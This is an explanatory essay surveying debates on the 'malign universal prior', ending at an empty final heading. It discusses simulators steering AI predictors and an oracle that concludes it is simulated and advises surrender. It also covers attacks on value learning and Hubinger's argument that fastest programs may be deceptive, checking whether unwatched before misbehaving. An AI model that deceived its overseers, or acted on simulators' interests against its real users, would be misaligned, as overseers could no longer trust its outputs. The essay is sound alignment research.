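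The simulators face a further problem if the approximation does run their program. To find out what the target will predict, they have to simulate her universe, including her computer, which is running a copy of them. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the innermost copy reaches the moment when the target reads its output, the simulators are long past that moment and can no longer change what they did. They might be able to guess the result without waiting for the simulation, but that would require forecasting the target's distant future in detail.

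A commenter replied that one can often influence a search without reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and use this to gain influence, without recreating the whole consultation. The commenter also argued that good prediction methods do not always favour speed, since exact calculations in physics can take an extremely long time to run.

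The two disagreed about how safe it is to ignore the difference between the prior and an approximation of it. The commenter pointed out that a chess program can play well even if it treats all moves beyond a certain depth as random, so crude models of the deeper layers may be good enough. But nostalgebraist thought the problem might be more like the flow of air over a wing. The layer of air that friction slows down is very thin, but a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The commenter agreed that the argument would fail if the approximation mattered in this way, but thought it probably didn't. Neither had a formal model that could settle the question.

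One candidate for such a model uses *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. The oracles avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. One participant suspected that simulators who tried to send a message this way would transmit only noise. For example, if the simulators always did the opposite of what the oracle predicted, the oracle could only give each option a probability of one half. The first commenter thought that the simulators could still transmit a lot of information if most actions were inconsistent with the oracle's answers. If only 2 out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions were consistent, the oracle's answer would narrow the possibilities by 99 bits.

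The lack of a computable prior also weakens the case against the simulators. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), computable approximations exist but don't guarantee accurate prediction in every computable world. An agent who uses one therefore can't rely on Wentworth's full guarantee.

A reader of Wyeth's post proposed a version with a narrower guarantee. It considers only programs within set limits on length and running time, and its total error is never much greater than that of the best such program. Another reader objected that the time limit would usually exclude our own universe, which takes far too much computation to simulate. The method would then have to rely on faster programs that happened to predict well, and some of these might have goals. Such programs could keep a good average record and still choose when to be wrong. This reader offered to pay perhaps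 $400 for a post explaining why the limit on total error would rule them out.

### Whether simulators would make the effort

Many civilisations might try to influence the same decision in different directions, and if their efforts cancelled out, none of them would have much reason to try. Xu argues that the civilisations are unlikely to be equally matched. A civilisation whose program is 20 bits shorter than its nearest rival's has about a million times as much influence. Civilisations with different values may also care about different decisions.

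Evenly matched rivals could still share their influence. Xu imagines 100 civilisations that each make an attempt with 1% probability, so each can expect about a hundredth of the resources at stake. Whether this arrangement holds depends on their decision theory. A CDT civilisation would treat the other 99 choices as fixed and try more often than agreed, and if all of them did so, the arrangement would fail. FDT civilisations that reason alike would keep to 1%, for the same reason that FDT twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

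If a civilisation tries to steer the prior only 1% of the time, the weight of its deceptive output is divided by 100, a reduction of about 7 bits. Christiano thinks the civilisation could often accept this reduction. If the simulators' weight were 1,000 times that of the true hypothesis, they would have 99.9% of the total, and after the reduction they would still have about 91%.

Cancellation would not make the prior trustworthy either. If most of an agent's probability for some event came from programs whose inhabitants were competing to influence her, her predictions would reflect the balance of power between them, and she would learn little from them about her own world. But she might not know which way the inhabitants would push. One reader of Wyeth's post objected that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any set of values, so she learns nothing about what the simulators want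 by believing it. Wyeth answered that a single dominant civilisation would have particular values, and that several might have enough in common to push in the same direction.

The attempt also takes computing power that the simulators could use for things they value in their own universe. The universal prior does not penalise slow programs, but the simulators still have to run the calculations. Xu replies that much of the computation would not have to be repeated for each universe they target. Simulators with the most computing power might need only a small share of it to simulate simpler universes. They would need more if a target's predictions depended on precise details of her history, because the simulation would then have to be very exact.

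The simulators also need a channel they can control. In the Game of Life, the simplest rules start reading a cell at the first moment, long before anyone exists to change it. Xu answers, following Christiano, that the true hypothesis has the same difficulty, since a camera also starts recording late in its universe's history. A program can specify some very large numbers in a few bits, so specifying a late start needn't take many. A rule could also wait for a pattern that would never occur naturally, which would give the simulators as long as they liked to prepare. Some rules read a cell at every time step, much faster than anyone could simulate the Earth, but the simulators could finish their calculations first and broadcast the results afterwards. If physics made a channel impossible to control, they would have to use the next simplest one.

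A CDT civilisation might have no reason to attempt any of this unless it suspects that it is inside a computation that someone in another universe is running. Otherwise, it would expect its actions to have no effect there. An FDT civilisation can act without that suspicion, as long as the target's predictions depend on its policy. One of Wyeth's commenters noted that some of the civilisations would need to follow a theory like UDT. The argument doesn't require most civilisations to do so. Xu calls it closer to an existence claim, because one sufficiently simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough.

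### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought the universal prior was simply good reasoning. If an agent using it concluded that she was probably in a simulation, he thought, people should take the possibility equally seriously, and nobody would have attacked her. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he credits several researchers he met at a conference, especially Sam Eisenstat, with persuading him otherwise.

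He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction leaves out the fact that anyone who reasons about our universe is also part of it. People know this about themselves, so they aren't surprised that their observations come from a brain or a robot's camera. Under the universal prior, observations might just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An agent who relies on it will find it remarkable that her observations come from a decision-maker, and she may accept a strange explanation for this. Vanessa Kosoy, another of the researchers he credits, traces the problem to bridge rules, the parts of hypotheses that specify where to read off the observations.

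Wyeth calls the agent's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Wei Dai compares the two on the assumption that they have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. Let K(*a* | *b*) be the number of extra bits needed to describe *a* once *b* is known. The lengths of the two hypotheses are then roughly:

- Real Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start | laws) + K(location of the planet | laws and start)
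- Simulated Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start | laws) + K(location of the simulation | laws and start)

The first terms are identical, and Dai sees no reason for the others to differ much. He imagines Adversaria building full-scale physical replicas of the planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. Suppose that each universe has 10²⁴ planets, so that a program needs about 80 bits to pick one out. Picking out a replica then takes the same 80 bits as picking out the original, and a trillion replicas together have a trillion times the original's weight. The 80 bits already include the 40 needed to pick one replica out of a trillion.

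Dai's conclusion also requires that civilisations like Predictoria's fairly often turn into civilisations like Adversaria's, though a large number of replicas could make up for a low rate. If only one civilisation in a million did so, and each of those built a trillion replicas, the replicas would still outweigh the originals by a million to one.

Wyeth reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to describe than the location of one particular decision-maker in Predictoria. Adversaria also has to locate her, but it considers only decision-makers, which saves most of the bits that the true hypothesis needs to specify her location. Wyeth isn't sure which description is longer, but he doesn't think the true hypothesis can be much longer than the Adversaria one, since Adversaria also has to produce intelligent life.

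He still sees many obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without help. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use the same description to find the decision-maker directly, and would not need Adversaria. Abram Demski pointed out to him that life probably also has to evolve fairly quickly, because very late moments may need long descriptions. Xu's point that some large numbers have short descriptions only partly answers this, since most do not.

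Adversaria's inhabitants must also have a lot of computing power and care greatly about influencing other universes, though Wyeth suspects that caring about this would be a philosophical mistake. They may need to coordinate with any similar civilisations, but computable universes may be unable to reason accurately about each other. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple. Its inhabitants must also be able to work out what Adversaria wants, which is hard if their own universe is simple and their resources are limited.

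Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth thinks Adversaria starts with no great advantage and loses probability as time passes without an intervention. He compares the reasoning to an argument for God's existence. A person might find it unlikely that she is a thinking being and not a rock, and infer that another thinking being created the universe with her in mind. She might then obey that being in case it punishes her by overturning the natural order. Wyeth had expected Solomonoff induction to reject this kind of argument, but he now thinks an agent using Solomonoff induction would take it more seriously than people do.

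He concludes that the malign prior argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", and Wentworth's and nostalgebraist's objections are also more about when the argument applies than about the inference itself. Whether it matters in practice is still disputed. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he doesn't know whether the question bears on AI alignment. Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. In his view, an agent whose hypotheses contain minds much more capable than her own is already using her resources badly. Kosoy disagrees with both. In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she argues that the same attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations of its observations, even if it never uses the universal prior.

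## An oracle that concludes it is being simulated

An argument in David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) supports Kosoy's view that the attack threatens more than users of the universal prior. Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle, a machine that honestly predicts what people will observe after a decision. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The government asks the oracle how likely it is that the president, ten years later, will approve of humanity's response if it goes to war, and how likely if it gives in.

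By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust, so the president would be happier with war. But the oracle considers that it might be in a simulation. A simulation that contains only the oracle and its observations would take little computing power, so there could be millions of simulated crises for every real one. The oracle therefore concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

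A natural reason to run such simulations is to influence real oracles, which cannot tell that they aren't copies, and through them the civilisations that take their advice. The oracle expects the aliens' values to be more common in the universe than humanity's, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. The simulators would show a copy a disapproving president if humanity went to war and an approving one if it gave in. The oracle predicts what it expects to see, so it forecasts approval for giving in. In the real world, humanity follows this advice and loses territory it could have kept.

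Suppose the oracle is 99.9999% confident that it is in a simulation. In the real world, the president would approve of war with 95% probability and of concession with 10% probability. If 60% of simulators favour the aliens and 40% favour humanity, the oracle forecasts a 60% chance of approval after concession and a 40% chance after war. The real-world probabilities change these forecasts by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Concession would still have the higher forecast if only 50.0001% of simulators favoured the aliens.

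Like Wyeth's reader, several commenters doubted that the oracle could learn anything about what simulators want. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power could probably learn something. He also thinks all simulators would want humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and serves those values.

Another commenter thought the oracle was defective, because it predicts badly in the only universe where its users exist. Matolcsi denies that it has made an elementary mistake. If all the simulators favour the aliens and run 999,999 copies for each original, the oracle's forecast is right 999,999 times in a million and wrong only in the real crisis.

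### Why the oracle doesn't need the universal prior

Christiano's simulators rely on having a short description, so a single simulation might be enough for them. Matolcsi's simulators can live in a universe much like ours and gain influence by running many simulations of important moments. He therefore sets aside several disputes about the universal prior, such as whether life can evolve in a very simple universe and whether anyone there could control a simple channel. Nobody can compute the prior, but the oracle needs only a reasonable guess about who runs simulations and why.

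Yudkowsky had described the same kind of attack by 2016 in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs similar to a given AI, and the given AI would then be unable to tell that it wasn't one of the simulations.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi gives a rough argument for expecting many simulations. He thinks humanity is living through the millennium in which a species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Biological minds in that position use a minute share of a universe's energy, because planets catch little of their stars' light, most planets never produce life, and a millennium is short. A civilisation that had spread across galaxies could use a large share. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating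 minds in humanity's position, the expected share spent on these simulations is about 10⁻¹⁸, which Matolcsi thinks still far exceeds the share used by the biological minds.

Unlike the universal prior, this argument compares resources and gives every observer equal weight. If Wyeth is right about that prior, a trillion copies may together carry little more weight than one. Counting also fails in an infinite universe, because there may be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones. The oracle then needs some way to weight them, and Matolcsi considers the universal prior one candidate. He treats Christiano's argument as the special case in which the oracle uses that prior.

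The inference from "there are many simulations" to "we are probably in one" is also open to dispute. In *Simulation Expectation*, Teruji Thomas (2024) gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, but he rejects the common assumption that finding many simulations would increase the chance that we are in one.

### The oracle and the farmer

The first of Matolcsi's two explanations for what went wrong is that the oracle and the people it advises should assign different probabilities to being in a simulation.

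He illustrates this with a poor farmer whose planet the government hands over to the aliens. The farmer asks why simulators who wanted only to influence oracles would simulate his life in such detail. He thinks he is more likely to be in the real world, or in a full simulation run for another purpose. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him, but it believes he doesn't.

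Suppose that for every real crisis there are a million simulations containing only the oracle and ten containing the whole of humanity. An oracle that counts every instance equally puts its chance of being real at about one in a million. The farmer exists only in the real world and the ten full simulations, so he puts his chance at one in eleven. Both have counted correctly, but if the government adopts the oracle's forecast, it acts on a probability that is wrong for everyone it governs.

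If the oracle and the humans had the same probability of being simulated, following its advice might not be so bad, since people who were probably in a simulation would also want whatever reward the simulators offered for giving in. One could try to equalize the probabilities by making the oracle assume that the people it hears from are as real as it is. Matolcsi thinks simulators could still exploit this oracle by simulating everyone on Earth, because controlling a real universe would be worth far more than the resources this would take.

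### Weighing a decision by what is at stake

Matolcsi considers his second explanation more important, which is that the government asked for a probability when it should have asked which choice had the higher expected value. In the real world, or *base world*, the outcome of the crisis decides who controls large parts of the universe. In a simulation that takes little compute, it affects only the few resources that the simulators have set aside.

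Let *p* be the probability of being in a simulation. Let V_base be how much better the right choice is than the wrong one in the base world, and V_sim the same difference in a simulation. If the two cases call for different choices, the agent should act as if she were not in a simulation when

(1 − *p*) × V_base > *p* × V_sim

Suppose *p* is 0.999999 and the stakes in the base world are ten billion times larger than in the simulation. If V_sim is 1, the left side is 0.000001 × 10,000,000,000 = 10,000, and the right side is about 1. The agent should therefore fight the war, even though she is almost certain that she is in a simulation where fighting is a mistake.

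| Chance of being in the base world | Weighted stakes in the base world | Weighted stakes in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 billion | 0.5 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | about 1 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | about 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | about 1 |

With these stakes, simulators would need to run about ten billion copies for each original before the copies' decisions mattered more overall. That figure is only an illustration, and the rule is only as reliable as the estimate of the stakes. Matolcsi thinks the ratio of stakes is very large because whoever controls the base world can use its planets to run millions of simulations of their own. He accepts that some simulations may be large if the simulators control a huge universe. But decisions in that universe would matter even more, so as a first approximation he treats base worlds as more important overall.

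He applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing about simulations, he thought he was probably in a short-lived one that had a decent chance of ending with a message of thanks in the sky. Yet he would not take a $100 bet on seeing the message, because money would be worthless to him if the simulation were about to end. He makes his decisions almost entirely as if he lived in the base world.

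One commenter objected that expected values don't get rid of the problem, because calculating them still requires a prior over worlds. Matolcsi agrees that some weighting is necessary. He claims that simulators can easily distort an agent's probabilities by making copies of her, but that this affects her expected values much less. If they put her in a tiny simulation, she has little reason to care what happens there. He considers an offer of something valuable outside the simulation a fair deal, and thinks it should influence her.

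In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he goes further and argues that such probabilities have no fixed meaning apart from values. He returns to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she chooses between two bets. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a piece if a random number generator succeeds, which it does with probability *q*. Her probability of heads is the *q* at which she has no preference between the bets.

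If two chocolates that she will forget are worth twice as much as one, the answer is one third. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is worth no more than eating it once, she cares only about getting at least one. Choosing heads gives her a 50% chance of that, and choosing the generator gives her a chance of ½*q* + ½(1 − (1 − *q*)²). The two chances are equal when *q* is about 38.2%. The probability she assigns to the same coin therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences. Likewise, the government can't use the oracle's figure of 99.9999% to guide its decision until someone decides how much a simulated outcome is worth.

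### The rule under CDT and FDT

A CDT agent can use this rule too. Her values must be impartial, so that she cares about people regardless of who they are, and scope-sensitive, so that saving a thousand planets matters a thousand times as much as saving one. Her act causes a large benefit if she is in the base world and a small one if she is in a simulation, and she multiplies each benefit by the probability of that case.

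An FDT agent reaches the same answer by adding up the effects of a single output. When *p* is 0.999999, there are 999,999 copies for each original. If the agent acts as if it is unsimulated, it gains 10 billion in the base world and loses 1 in each simulation, for a total loss of 999,999. The gain is about 10,000 times the loss, the same ratio as for the CDT agent.

In the earlier example with 999 copies, the CDT agent obeyed because the stakes were only 500 times larger for the original. If they had been ten billion times larger, she would have refused. Some of the protection people credit to FDT therefore comes from caring about large consequences in the base world.

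Even when the stakes favour obeying, FDT offers additional protection against simulators who copy only agents they expect to obey. But Matolcsi doesn't expect such considerations to matter often at present. In the comments on *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he considers how one's choices correlate with those of agents in other universes, and concludes that it is almost always right to do what seems best on causal grounds, except that one should be somewhat kinder to beings with different values.

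### Selfish agents and generous simulators

The rule hardly helps an agent who cares only about what happens to her, whichever observer she is. Pain in a simulation is as bad for her as pain in the base world, so V_base and V_sim may be about equal. If so, and *p* is 0.999999, the simulation outweighs the base world by almost a million to one.

Matolcsi has no complete answer for selfish people. He suspects that it makes no sense to care about "this me" but not about other copies. He thinks a person can coherently care more about others the more similar they are to her, and so care a great deal about her copies. Such a person might still have most at stake in the base world if she could use her wealth there to run many happy simulations of herself. But if she couldn't, the combined rewards of a million copies could easily be enough to make her obey.

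Simulators can also change the stakes by offering simulated AIs rewards in the real universe. Matolcsi proposes such a scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humanity builds an AI that shares its values, it could later simulate AIs that do not. Any simulated AI that took power but spared the humans would receive ten planets in the real universe. A paperclip-maximizing AI would therefore lose one planet by sparing humanity in the real universe and gain ten by doing so in a simulation. If *p* is the probability that it is in a simulation, it should spare humanity when 10 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

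Such a scheme takes a lot of the simulators' resources. If they run *N* copies for each original, the original's chance of being real is 1/(*N* + 1), so they must offer each copy more than 1/*N* of what the original would give up. Together, the *N* rewards must be worth more to the target than the original's sacrifice. Running more copies makes each reward smaller but doesn't reduce the total. The deal can still benefit both sides if they value things differently. Matolcsi would happily exchange ten distant planets for an Earth with living people on it, while a paperclip maximiser would rather have the ten planets.

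AIs with limited goals are easier to influence. An AI that wants only to survive gains little from an extra planet but loses everything if the simulators switch it off. Matolcsi would guarantee this AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, and give it at most a 25% chance if it refused to cooperate at all. Suppose handing over power would reduce its chance of survival in the base world by one percentage point. In a simulation, the same act would raise its chance by at least 75 points, so it should hand over power if *p*, the probability that it is in a simulation, is above about 1.3%.

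An agent with unlimited values faces the opposite danger, because someone could always promise a reward large enough to outweigh any stakes in the base world. A commenter on the oracle post argued that anyone could repeatedly exploit such an agent by promising infinite resources outside the simulation in return for $5. Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* avoids this by limiting how much each set of possible worlds can contribute to an agent's total utility. If a world gets one part in 20,000 of the agent's concern, an infinite reward there does not increase its share.

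### A predictor with no stakes

The oracle cannot apply the rule. Its only task is to predict what it will observe, and it has no preference between war and concession, so it has no values to assign to V_base and V_sim. An agent that has not yet learned what it values would also struggle to fill in these terms.

The oracle's users could do the weighing themselves by asking for its forecast on the assumption that the crisis is real. Matolcsi makes a similar assumption when he answers everyday questions about rain or inflation. For the president, asking this way would restore the forecasts of 95% approval for war and 10% for concession. This approach works only if the oracle can answer a question about a world it thinks it is almost certainly not in. One commenter proposed building the assumption into the oracle's goal, so that it would aim to give accurate answers to its makers in the base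 world and ignore its accuracy in simulations.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all, since no known task would require it to. But this would exclude a topic that a capable AI would naturally consider, for example when trying to explain why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations. Matolcsi thinks none of this will probably matter in practice for some time, because a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

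## An AI that learns its goals, and the attempt to filter out simulation hypotheses

Matolcsi's rule works only for an agent that knows what it values. Many designs for advanced AI instead have the AI infer its utility function, the measure of how good each outcome is, from evidence such as human behaviour, because nobody can write down everything people care about. In a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's argument about the universal prior, a commenter pointed out that simulators could attack this inference.

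The commenter imagined an alien superintelligence called Mu that has strong incentives to simulate a particular AI. Any realistic AI is far simpler than its environment, so it has to reason about the environment in general terms instead of modeling it exactly. If the AI finds good grounds to think Mu would simulate it, it should conclude that it is probably in one of Mu's simulations. The commenter therefore expected the problem to arise in most realistic designs, including those that never use the universal prior.

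### A teacher who only looks human

If the AI already knew its utility function and followed UDT, it would act as if it were outside the simulation. The commenter added that the AI would reach the same answer without UDT by weighing the stakes, as Matolcsi does.

An AI that is still learning its values can't make this comparison. Suppose it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a teacher's goals from the teacher's behaviour. Mu could surround its simulated AIs with "mumans", who pass for humans but have Mu's values. An AI that thinks it is probably in Mu's simulation will conclude that its teacher is probably a muman.

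Suppose the AI gives odds of 999 to 1 that its teacher is a muman. Humans and mumans have behaved identically so far, so watching longer doesn't change the odds. One plan is worth 100 by human values and nothing by Mu's, and another is the reverse. The AI values the first at 0.1 and the second at 99.9, so it chooses the second, which serves Mu.

The AI could try to correct for this by giving simulations less weight because less is at stake in them. But the stakes in the real world are measured in human values, while the stakes in the simulation are measured in Mu's values, and observing the teacher doesn't determine how to convert between them. If the AI happened to count one unit of Mu's values as a trillion units of human values, the simulation would still outweigh a real world with ten billion times the resources. UDT doesn't help, because it ranks policies by a utility function it takes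 as given.

Another participant couldn't see the danger, since Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. If every copy acts as if it were outside a simulation, the simulated ones will learn Mu's values, but the real one will learn human values because it is watching real humans. On this view, Mu can influence the real AI only if that AI takes Mu into account. The participant asked whether the argument assumed that all learning of values must use something like the unfiltered universal prior. Alternatively, perhaps an AI that is unsure of its values can't dismiss simulations because it might turn out to care about the simulators.

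The answer was that simulation hypotheses are hard to filter out because it is unclear how to specify them. The participant, who had not realised that the AI's designers would need a formal definition, accepted this. A person can ignore Mu without defining a simulation, but a program can't remove a class of hypotheses until somebody tells it how to recognise them. Another reply to the original comment agreed that UDT fixes some problems, but said that something like the universal prior plays a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function.

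### Excluding simulations by what they describe

The most direct filter would delete every program that describes simulators. Such programs are hard to recognise, because they specify only a universe's laws and starting conditions, and the simulators evolve later. Even a reliable test for simulations might miss some attacks. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives two examples. In both, humans ask a predictor what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so that they can read the answer without waiting.

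In the first, aliens set aside some of their galaxies for "zoos", real planets that resemble those where life evolves naturally. Nanobots on these planets alter what the person in the room writes. Like the replicas in Wei Dai's version of Adversaria, the zoos contain no simulated people, so a filter that removes simulations would not remove them.

In the second, the program reasons in general terms about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo and predicts accordingly, without explicitly representing a universe. A filter that searched programs for simulated worlds would therefore find nothing to remove.

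The designers could instead change the question they ask the AI. It might predict what usually follows its data across all possible universes, or what follows the data on Earth if Earth is not in a simulation. In another forum discussion, a participant thought that an AI built to answer the first question would be dangerous even if its only task was to imitate people, but that one built to answer the second could be safe. A critic replied that an AI assuming it isn't in a simulation seems defective, because designers shouldn't build in assumptions that might be false.

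The first participant answered that the AI would only have to be right about whether it is in a simulation. With unlimited data of the right kind, it would eventually detect any simulators who intervene, and those who never intervene would not affect its predictions. But no real AI has unlimited data, and the participant conceded that convincing an AI that it isn't being simulated would remain a problem for whoever trains it.

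### Penalising slow programs

A filter based on running time can be applied without working out what a program describes. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the logarithm is to base two, doubling the running time reduces the program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Suppose one program is 1,000 bits long and runs for 2⁵⁰ steps, and another is 990 bits long and runs for 2⁸⁰. Under the universal prior, the second has 2¹⁰ times the weight of the first. Under the speed prior, their totals are 1,050 and 1,070, so the first has 2²⁰ times the weight of the second.

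In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu writes that this might disadvantage simulators, because their program has to run for a very long time before it prints anything useful. He adds that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate.

The penalty is also mild. A program that takes a million times as long as another loses only about 20 bits. In Christiano's illustrative figures, the simulators lead by 400 bits, so they would have to be about 10¹²⁰ times slower than the true hypothesis to lose that lead. The true hypothesis may also have to run a universe for billions of years, in which case it would incur a heavy penalty too.

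A stricter penalty might work better, but it could also impair the AI's learning. One forum participant pointed out that predicting a person may require something as complex as emulating a brain, and that a deceptive component need not add much complexity to that. Only an extreme penalty would then rule out the deceptive component, and such a penalty might make learning infeasible or cause the AI to generalise badly.

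Taylor doubts that the speed prior would work, because a program that reasons about zoos in general terms can be both short and fast. A commenter on her post objected that such a program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they wanted it to print. The discussion of nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) raised a similar question about any prior that simulators might attack. According to nostalgebraist, simulators can control a prior only if understanding it well enough to do so takes less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such differences are very common, since algorithms that solve the same problem usually vary widely in efficiency. The commenter agreed that a malign program would have to be more efficient than the algorithm that runs it. A penalty on running time might not remove such a program.

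### Hubinger's objection to speed

Christiano conjectured that the fastest program for a task would never be deceptive, because a deceptive program needs extra time to check whether its training is over and it can safely misbehave. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger argues against this conjecture in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), where he treats the fastest program as the smallest circuit that solves the task.

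Some tasks require learning, such as classifying an image based on a set of training examples. Hubinger supposes that the smallest circuit for a large collection of such tasks first searches for a model that performs well and then runs it. He also supposes that the search finds a deceptive model on one of the tasks. He then combines the collection into one large task, which the same circuit solves. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore sometimes deceptive.

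The argument works because the fastest search doesn't always find the fastest model. Suppose a search of 1,000 steps finds a model that runs in 50 steps, and a search of 5,000 steps finds one that runs in 20. The first method takes 1,050 steps in total and the second takes 5,020, so a penalty on total time favours the first. Its model runs for 30 more steps than the task requires, and could use them to work out whether anyone is checking its answers.

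A commenter asked why the fastest program would search at all when it could have the right responses built in. Hubinger replied that a table of responses grows with every task, whereas a learning method needs about the same amount of computation for each one. With enough tasks, learning needs less computation than the table. The commenter still expected good shortcuts to beat learning. Another commenter observed that Hubinger had shown two open problems to be equivalent, since a single task with a deceptive smallest circuit exists if and only if a collection of tasks with one exists. The proof therefore doesn't establish that either exists.

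Opinion remained divided. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof and argues that favouring speed generally works against deception. It also argues that neural networks never have a pure speed prior, because their training favours simplicity too. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses the hope that a sharp time penalty would eliminate the extra computation that deception needs, and cites Hubinger's argument as a rebuttal. Hubinger concluded that a time penalty might be part of a solution but can't be the whole solution.

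Taylor mentions a more severe penalty on computation, which comes from using a neural network that never reuses parameters, so each step of the computation needs its own. Christiano told her that such networks are probably benign, but it is not clear how to extend the argument to networks that reuse parameters. Those networks can specify a lot of computation with few parameters. A large enough one could run the Game of Life, and Taylor thinks it would have the same problem as Solomonoff induction.

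### Keeping the choice of language secret

Xu also considers making the prior unpredictable. An agent could let very precise historical data determine which programming language she uses, depriving simulators of the 20 to 30 bits that he thinks they save by targeting particular languages. To find out her language, the simulators would have to reproduce her history in the same detail. If none of them could, no civilisation would have a large lead over the others, and perhaps none would bother with her decision.

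Xu notes that some civilisations might be able to simulate history that precisely. Those that couldn't might still coordinate with one another and share the influence. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would remove only the advantage that comes from knowing the language. If simulators had a 400-bit lead and 30 bits came from knowing the language, they would keep the other 370.

### Weighting predictors by importance

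Simulators also save bits by concentrating on important decisions, which Solomonoff induction can't do. Taylor considers giving the predictor the same advantage through a "naturalized" method, which treats the predictor as part of the world and identifies which of the world's predictors it might be.

Aliens could respond with what she calls simulation warfare. They guess what data the humans' predictor has received, build many predictors of the same kind, and feed them those data followed by a manipulative message. Suppose they build 999,999 for every real one. If the humans' predictor gives all one million the same weight, it will assign a probability of 99.9999% to receiving the aliens' message next.

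The real predictor's decision has more influence on the universe, so Taylor asks whether weighting predictors by importance would help. If the real one counted ten billion times as much as each of the others, the chance of the aliens' message would fall to about 0.01%. But the designers would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If their measure overrated some worthless regions of space by a factor of ten billion, the aliens could cancel the correction by giving their zoos control of those regions. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right before the predictor had learned anything, and reports that Christiano was too.

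A commenter replied that nobody needs to design a measure of importance, because an agent with the correct utility function would weigh its decisions properly. But the commenter saw that this only moves the problem to the utility function. If the agent learns that function by watching a teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt the function, just as Mu does.

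The same commenter suggested a two-stage defence. The first stage would make the true hypothesis about as probable as the malign ones, for example by letting hypotheses refer to the agent's source code using only a few bits. "Find the place where this code is running" would then be a short description of the agent's location.

The second stage deals with the malign hypotheses that remain. These must usually match the true hypothesis in predicting the teacher's behaviour, because they lose weight whenever they are seen to be wrong. The agent could therefore learn what the teacher wants mainly from periods when its hypotheses agree, and give little weight to the rest. The commenter thought this would teach it the teacher's instrumental goals, the aims that serve whatever the teacher ultimately wants. Another participant considered this a decent approach for people who needed only those goals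 and planned to build up from them in steps.

### Separating the physics from the reading rule

Another proposal changes how the prior treats the two main parts of a hypothesis, the laws of physics and the rule that picks out the agent's observations. The laws are short to state but may take enormous computing power to run, while the rule is easy to run but long to describe. Simulators gain their advantage mainly from that rule.

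The proposal, made in a forum discussion, combines a preference for simplicity with a preference for easy computation. It builds each hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior, to serve as the physics.
2. Choose a number *n*, using a simple distribution that often gives large values.
3. Pick at random a finite automaton with *n* states. This is a very simple machine that reads digits one by one and moves between a fixed set of states.
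4. Feed the program's output through the automaton to get the predicted observations.

Every hypothesis now has a large allowance for its reading rule, so the simulators should no longer gain an advantage from a channel with a short description.

A critic had once considered something similar but had trouble with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. Such a universe is short to describe, and the reading rule could by itself select the computation that the simulators want. The proposer replied that this selection would be very improbable. To pick out a program of *n* bits, the automaton needs at least about *n* particular states. If it has *m* states, and *m* is much larger than *n*, the chance that a random automaton contains them is about *m*⁻ⁿ. For a 100-bit program and an automaton with a million states, the chance is about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, whereas the universal prior would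 give the program a weight of about 10⁻³⁰.

The critic still worried about trying to write down the right prior, because an attacker could exploit any flaw its designers missed. The proposer thought many flaws would be harmless, because simulators who evolve in universes that a flawed prior favours would tend to share the flaw and so waste effort on targets that fit it. The critic preferred an AI that reasons at least as well as any attacker among its hypotheses, though neither approach had been proved to work. If attackers noticed that some decisions mattered more than others, the AI should notice this too and adjust its own priorities.

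### Acting only when the hypotheses agree

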